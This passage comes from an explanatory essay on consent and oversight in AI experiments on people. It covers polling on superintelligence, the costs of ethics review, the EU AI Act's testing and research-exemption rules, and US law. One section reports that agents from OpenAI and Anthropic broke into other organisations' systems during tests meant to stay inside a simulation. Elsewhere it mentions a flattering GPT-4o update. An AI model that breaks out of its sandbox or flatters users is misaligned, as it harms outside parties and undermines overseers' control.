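The institute published a poll alongside the statement. In it, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as 95% of Americans not wanting "a race to superintelligence". The 64% figure is a better measure of support for the ban, since people who don't support the present course may be undecided or want something milder.

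Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that his organisation had. But its national poll covered only Americans. People in Kenya or Brazil would face the same danger from a superintelligent system built in California but can't vote there. Children can't vote at all, though they would live with the result longest.

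The statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong or who should measure it. Suppose 60% of people would accept a 1% chance of everyone's death in return for faster medical progress. The other 40% would run the same risk against their will. Van de Poel's safeguards against the majority can't help them, because nobody can withdraw from an extinction or receive compensation after it. A bare majority therefore seems too little, but requiring unanimity would let one person block the project. A threshold such as two thirds of voters in each of many countries would be a compromise, though the theory gives no reason to choose that particular number.

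Representatives may also misunderstand what they approve. *Reflections on the ethics of social experimentation* (Humphreys, 2015) describes a hypothetical case in which community groups ask a researcher to find out whether street lights reduce violent crime in slums. The subjects are the criminals, who would be unlikely to consent. The groups speak for the residents, but criminals may take revenge for the lights, and the groups may accept this danger because they trust the researchers' forecasts too much. Humphreys recommends explaining to partner organisations how likely a study is to miss a real effect, and showing them mock tables of results in advance. A parliament deciding on an AI experiment would need at least as much information, preferably from someone other than the company.

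Supporters of faster development can answer that a ban has victims too, if superintelligent AI would have cured diseases that people now die of. Nobody can count these people, because nobody knows what such a system would achieve. Medical researchers have tried to measure the harm caused by delay in their own field.

### The cost of review

Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer who served on Stanford University's review board, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* that ethics review now causes far more deaths than it prevents. Astral Codex Ten, a psychiatrist's blog, retells his examples in a sympathetic book review. In the 1980s, an international trial called ISIS-2 tested aspirin and the drug streptokinase on people having heart attacks. British doctors could use common sense in explaining the trial. An American board required a four-page form that listed even the risk that aspirin might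 taste bad, and patients had to sign it while having a heart attack. Relative to population, the United States recruited patients a hundred times more slowly than Britain, which delayed the trial by six months. The treatment cut deaths almost by half, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that the delay led to about 6,000 deaths.

In another case, Michigan hospitals taking part in a study asked nurses to remind doctors to follow a safety checklist. The federal office that supervises review boards stopped the study and demanded consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, although many of the patients were unconscious. The office relented after public protest. According to the review, the checklists saved about 1,500 lives during the study. The study looks like a good candidate for a waiver under the Common Rule's conditions, so the mistake lay partly in how officials applied the rule.

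Such figures come from multiplying the lives a treatment saves each year by the length of the delay in years. For ISIS-2, 12,000 lives a year times half a year gives 6,000 lives. This assumes that doctors would have adopted the treatment as soon as they had the results. It also uses a trial that succeeded. When a treatment turns out to be useless or harmful, delaying its trial doesn't cause deaths in this way, so a fair average has to include those trials too.

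The review estimates, with low confidence, that delays kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. It also cites Australian cancer specialists who attributed 60 deaths a year to delays in their country's cancer trials. The same rate in the American population would mean roughly 750 deaths a year, which is far below 10,000, though cancer is only one field. By contrast, Whitney found five people in 25 years who had died unexpectedly in research. These deaths happened despite ethics review, so they don't show how many deaths it prevented.

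Hans Jonas, the philosopher who feared that research turns people into things, would have rejected this way of counting. He called progress "an optional goal" and thought that society could survive disease better than injustice. His view explains why researchers may not force people into a trial, even one that would save thousands. It is much less convincing as a defence of a consent form about the taste of aspirin, because that form protected nobody's rights.

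Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, support review boards in principle but think the boards have entered an era of "hyper-protectionism". One author wanted to take part in his own brain-imaging experiment, and his board asked, "How will the investigator consent himself?" Another never got approval to examine students who had survived a lightning strike. These are researchers' accounts of their own disputes, and the boards might describe them differently.

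Morris and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Levari and colleagues gave mock review boards a series of invented proposals and gradually reduced the number of unethical ones. The reviewers kept rejecting about the same share of proposals, apparently because they had widened their idea of what was unethical. This suggests that a board with few dangerous studies to review may start to find danger in harmless ones.

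To restore the balance, Morris and colleagues propose ten principles they call the Mudd Code. Boards would finish each review within about three weeks, record their meetings for the public and sign their comments. Studies no riskier than daily life would get only an expedited review. The boards would also give great weight to the wishes of informed volunteers, including those who let researchers infect them to test a vaccine. More than 15,000 people joined such trials between 1980 and 2021, and none is known to have died.

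If every small A/B test needed a full review, even a three-week wait would be too long for AI companies, and some might release new versions untested instead. The Common Rule already has a faster procedure for minimal-risk studies on an official list. One experienced reviewer may approve such a study, but only the full board may reject it. The rule also lets researchers change a study without waiting for approval if subjects face an immediate hazard. Under such rules, OpenAI could still have withdrawn its flattering update overnight.

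Faster review boards would not fill the gap that van de Poel's democratic bodies are meant to fill. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, though Morris and colleagues complain that boards do so anyway. The rule makes sense for a survey about politics, where a board could otherwise block research because it disliked the likely conclusions. But a study of how to make chatbots more persuasive might be harmless to its volunteers and still help someone manipulate millions of voters. A board could approve that study within a day without anyone having considered those voters.

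## What the law requires of AI tests on people

An AI company can choose to follow the rules that bind university researchers, but it usually has no legal duty to do so. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI and requires informed consent before a company tests certain systems on people. The United States has no comparable federal law, and a company's duties there depend mostly on who pays for the test and what the company claims about its product.

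### Which tests the EU rule covers

Articles 60 and 61 of the Act govern "testing in real world conditions", which means trying out an AI system temporarily, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. They apply only to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. The list includes software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets public benefits, but not a chatbot for everyday questions.

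The two articles also apply only before a company puts a system on the market or into service. They would not have covered OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update, both because ChatGPT was a general chatbot and because it was already on sale. They would not have covered Facebook's change to its News Feed either.

The original Article 60, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 60*, covered only the uses listed in Annex III. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended it to AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. The amendment did not change Article 61, which sets out the consent rules.

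The amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 60 and 61. Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* gives the same date for the consent rules.

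Because of this timing, a company that tests a hiring program on real applicants must already get their consent, but a company that sells such a program has no high-risk duties until December 2027. For programs it sells to private employers before then, those duties will apply only if it later changes the design significantly.

Testing a system under Article 60 normally spares a company the Act's full duties, because a test that meets the conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market. Mollen notes that the Act exempts real-world AI research from many of its demands. Until December 2027 the exemption gives companies little advantage, because selling the system untested doesn't trigger those duties either. The law currently makes releasing a system untested easier than testing it, which is the outcome Meyer warns about.

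### How a company gets permission

Suppose a company wants to test software that ranks job applicants for a supermarket chain. Under the amended *Article 60* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it must first write a plan that describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants and duration, and how the company will monitor it. It must then send the plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale are lawful. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval.

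An American drug company may also generally start a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. But the drug trial also needs explicit approval from an ethics review board. Article 60 preserves any ethics review that other laws require but doesn't add one. The hiring test could therefore go ahead even if nobody outside the company and the supermarket had read the plan.

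The company must register the test in an EU database, but under Article 71 the entry becomes public only if the company agrees. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why. Qualified staff must supervise the test, and the company and the supermarket must agree in writing on who is responsible for what. The company must report any serious incident and act immediately to limit the harm or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The authority can inspect without warning, and the company is liable for damage under ordinary liability law.

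### Consent, withdrawal and reversal

Before the test, each applicant must freely give informed consent. Article 61 requires the company to explain the nature and aims of the test, its conditions and expected length, and the applicant's right to refuse or leave. It must also tell her how to have the software's decisions reversed or disregarded, and give her the test's registration number and a contact. The company must date and document her consent and give her a copy.

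The article requires the company to mention any "possible inconvenience" of taking part, but its text doesn't mention risks. The Common Rule, by contrast, requires researchers to describe reasonably foreseeable risks. An applicant whom faulty software might rank last faces more than an inconvenience. An authority could insist that her consent isn't informed unless she knows about that risk, but the company could argue that the article's wording doesn't require it to tell her.

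The company can't rely on her agreement to its privacy policy instead. *Recital 141* (AI Act Service Desk), in the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes consent to a test from consent to the use of personal data.

The applicant may withdraw at any time without giving a reason and without suffering for it, and may ask the company to delete her personal data immediately and permanently. Her withdrawal doesn't affect what the company has already done. The right to refuse is real only if the supermarket has a person read the applications of everyone who says no, and treats those applicants no worse than the rest.

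Finally, people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This condition covers only the software's output, not its consequences. If the supermarket rejects an applicant on the software's advice and hires someone else the next day, cancelling the advice doesn't give her the job. The safest way to comply would be to let managers choose as before and compare the software's ranking with their choices afterwards.

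### Tests by the police and tests on roads

The Act allows a test for law enforcement without consent if asking for it would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may then have any negative effect on the subjects, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards. These tests are recorded in a non-public section of the database.

Taken literally, the ban on negative effects is strict. In a test like the one in Stratumseind, where software alerted officers to signs of aggression, an officer would break the ban by stopping an innocent man because of a false alert. The police could comply by recording the alerts without acting on them and checking later which were right. But a man who doesn't know about the test can't complain if the police break the ban, so he depends on the authority's inspections.

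A new provision, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in cars, trains and aircraft. A state that allows them must first adopt a framework for the tests. The tester must agree a plan with an authority, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The frameworks must include Article 60's consent rule but not its requirement that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because the effects of a crash can't be undone.

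The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test. A passenger in an experimental car clearly participates, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of it probably doesn't. If pedestrians did count, a road test would need everyone's consent, which would raise Hansson's veto problem again. If they don't, as is more likely, someone in Elaine Herzberg's position has to rely on the framework's general duty to protect health and safety.

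### The exemption for research before marketing

The Act doesn't apply to most laboratory work. Article 2(8), reproduced by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing. A separate exemption covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

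There is good reason for this, because a model used only in the laboratory can't be used to reject a job applicant, and a small research group could hardly afford the paperwork that the Act requires for a finished product.

Liane Colonna, who teaches law at Stockholm University, criticised the exemption while the Act was still a draft. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) summarises her argument that the exemption overlooks how public and private organisations from several disciplines now share research projects. In her paper's title, she asks whether the exemption is a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", in which an organisation arranges its work so that lighter rules apply. For example, a company could develop a product with a university and describe the project as science until the product was ready to sell. Mollen's loophole works the other way round, with academics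 avoiding review by letting a company collect the data.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct that defeats a law's purpose without breaking it, and classifies the ways firms might do this under the AI Act. One way would be to exploit unclear terms. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that EU law has no single definition of scientific research. The Act still covers a commercial tool that a laboratory uses only for research, but it is unclear whether it covers a system built for practical use and later reserved for research. The article also warns that reading the research exemption too strictly could hinder legitimate collaboration.

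The adopted Act addresses part of Colonna's concern, because a company can't avoid Article 60 by calling a real-world product test "development". The exemption for purely scientific systems is a bigger gap. A team that built a bot solely to study persuasion might be exempt even if it tested the bot on the public, and then only the team's own ethics rules would protect the people involved.

### The dispute over the 2026 incidents

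The exemption became important when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats the case as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests.

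The companies have a serious argument that Article 2(8) exempts tests of a model's hacking skills if they had not yet released the model. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes real-world testing, and that the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing done outside a simulated environment to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. That definition fits these incidents badly, because the tests were supposed to stay inside a simulation.

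The Commission would have a stronger case over any model that was already on the market when the company tested it, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. Exempt research must still comply with other EU law, so the exemption does not permit breaking into a computer.

On 6 December 2026 Stanciuc reported that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies. If it opens the formal investigations expected that month, the companies risk fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how the Commission would conduct certain proceedings under the Act only in July. Articles 60 and 61 could not have protected the organisations that the agents entered, because nobody knew beforehand whom to ask for consent.

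The EU does require a third party's consent in one case where the person is easy to identify. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned AI systems meant to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Because the ban applies to ordinary releases as well as tests, the law can require consent for a deployment without classifying it as an experiment.

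### Why the Common Rule misses most company tests

Most company tests in the United States fall outside the Common Rule, because no federal agency pays for them or because they aren't meant to produce generalizable knowledge. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the rule in the health department, discussed the difficulties of applying it to AI research at a workshop recorded in OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). Extending the rule to private companies would probably take an act of Congress.

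Published AI research usually seeks general knowledge, but much of it mentions neither ethics review nor consent. For *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) had a language model read two years of papers from NeurIPS and three years from AAAI, both large AI conferences. Of the papers that collected new data from people, 25.8% reported an independent ethics review and 17.5% reported consent. At NeurIPS, 43.8% reported consent, compared with 2.6% at AAAI, perhaps partly because NeurIPS gives authors a checklist that asks about research on people. Some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it.

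McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, also points out that even when people consent to a company's study, the company sometimes asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement before they try a new model. Even if the agreement lets them report harm, its legal language may frighten them into keeping quiet.

### Maryland's law and the complaint against Facebook

A 2002 Maryland law requires all research on human subjects, whoever funds it, to follow the federal regulations. The year before, the state's highest court had severely criticised a study that measured lead in the blood of children living in partly decontaminated Baltimore houses.

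In 2014 James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, who taught law at the University of Maryland, asked the state's attorney general to act under this law against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid. Facebook had run the emotional contagion study, and OkCupid had run tests in which it told badly matched users that they were a good match. Grimmelmann and Henry argued that both companies had done research on people without the consent and review that Maryland requires. No enforcement action is known to have followed.

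Grimmelmann and Henry's argument was strong against Facebook because it had published a paper about how emotions spread among people in general. The argument would be weaker against most A/B tests, because Maryland law uses the federal definition of research along with the federal duties. The law is also hard to enforce against a company that publishes nothing, since Grimmelmann and Henry could complain about Facebook's study only because they had read about it.

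### What the DETOUR Act would have required

In 2019 US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, proposed the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. It would have barred online services with more than 100 million users from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as informed consent, and neither would the consent of a child under 13.

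The bill would also have required each company to tell users at least every 90 days which experiments it had run on them, and to set up an independent review board with the power to reject experiments. Senators reintroduced it in later years, but it did not become law.

The bill would have ruled out Facebook's main defence, and it applied whether or not a company sought general knowledge. Its weakness was that it covered even low-risk behavioural experiments. Comparing two places to display a chatbot's sources is arguably a study of behaviour, so a company might have needed every user's consent to run the comparison, even though it could move the sources for everyone without asking. A better bill would have let the review board waive consent for low-risk tests, as boards do under the Common Rule. The bill's size limit would also have excluded Koko, although Koko's users were in more distress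 than most of Facebook's.

### What consumer protection law can do

Without such a law, American users depend mainly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC would have an easy case against a company that promised not to experiment on its users and then did. A case against a company that never mentioned experiments would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that the omission was misleading.

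The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Users can't avoid a secret test, but substantial injury is harder to show. The average effect in Facebook's study was tiny, and under the commission's 1980 policy statement, emotional distress ordinarily doesn't make a practice unfair. The privacy group EPIC asked the FTC in 2014 to investigate the study as deceptive, but the commission brought no case specifically about it.

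The FTC's powers are more useful once it has found a violation. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum, which had misled users about facial recognition, to delete the models it had developed with their photos. Such an order partly solves the problem that people can't withdraw their data from a trained model, though this one came only after a federal investigation. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

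In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. These demands are not findings of wrongdoing, though they could show whether the companies' safety promises matched what they did. But a company that made no promises and caused no measurable injury would face little risk under consumer protection law, even if it had never asked its users for consent.

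### The same test by three organisations

Suppose 1,000 American adults with symptoms of depression talk to a chatbot every evening for eight weeks. Each person is randomly assigned one of two versions, and the organisation running the test compares the two groups' moods at the end. That organisation could be a university with a federal grant, a drug company developing a treatment for depression, or an AI company improving a companion app.

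| Before the test | University | Drug company | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main federal rules | Common Rule | FDA rules for medical devices | Consumer protection law |
| Approval by an ethics review board | Required | Required | Not required |
| Permission from a regulator | Usually not required | Required if the risk is significant | Not required |
| Informed consent | Required unless the board waives it | Required, with narrow exceptions | Not required, but the company may not deceive users |
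| Explanation of foreseeable risks | Required as part of consent | Required as part of consent | No general duty |

The AI company may have duties under state law. California, for example, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, whether or not the companies experiment with the product. If the company wanted to learn about depression in general, Maryland would also require a board's approval and participants' consent, unless the board waived consent. In the EU, a text-only companion would normally not be high-risk, so Articles 60 and 61 wouldn't apply to it.

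The FDA's authority depends largely on what a product is meant to do. If the AI company advertised its app as a treatment for depression, it would take on the drug company's duties. It can usually avoid those duties by offering the app to the same people as a companion and making no claims about their health.
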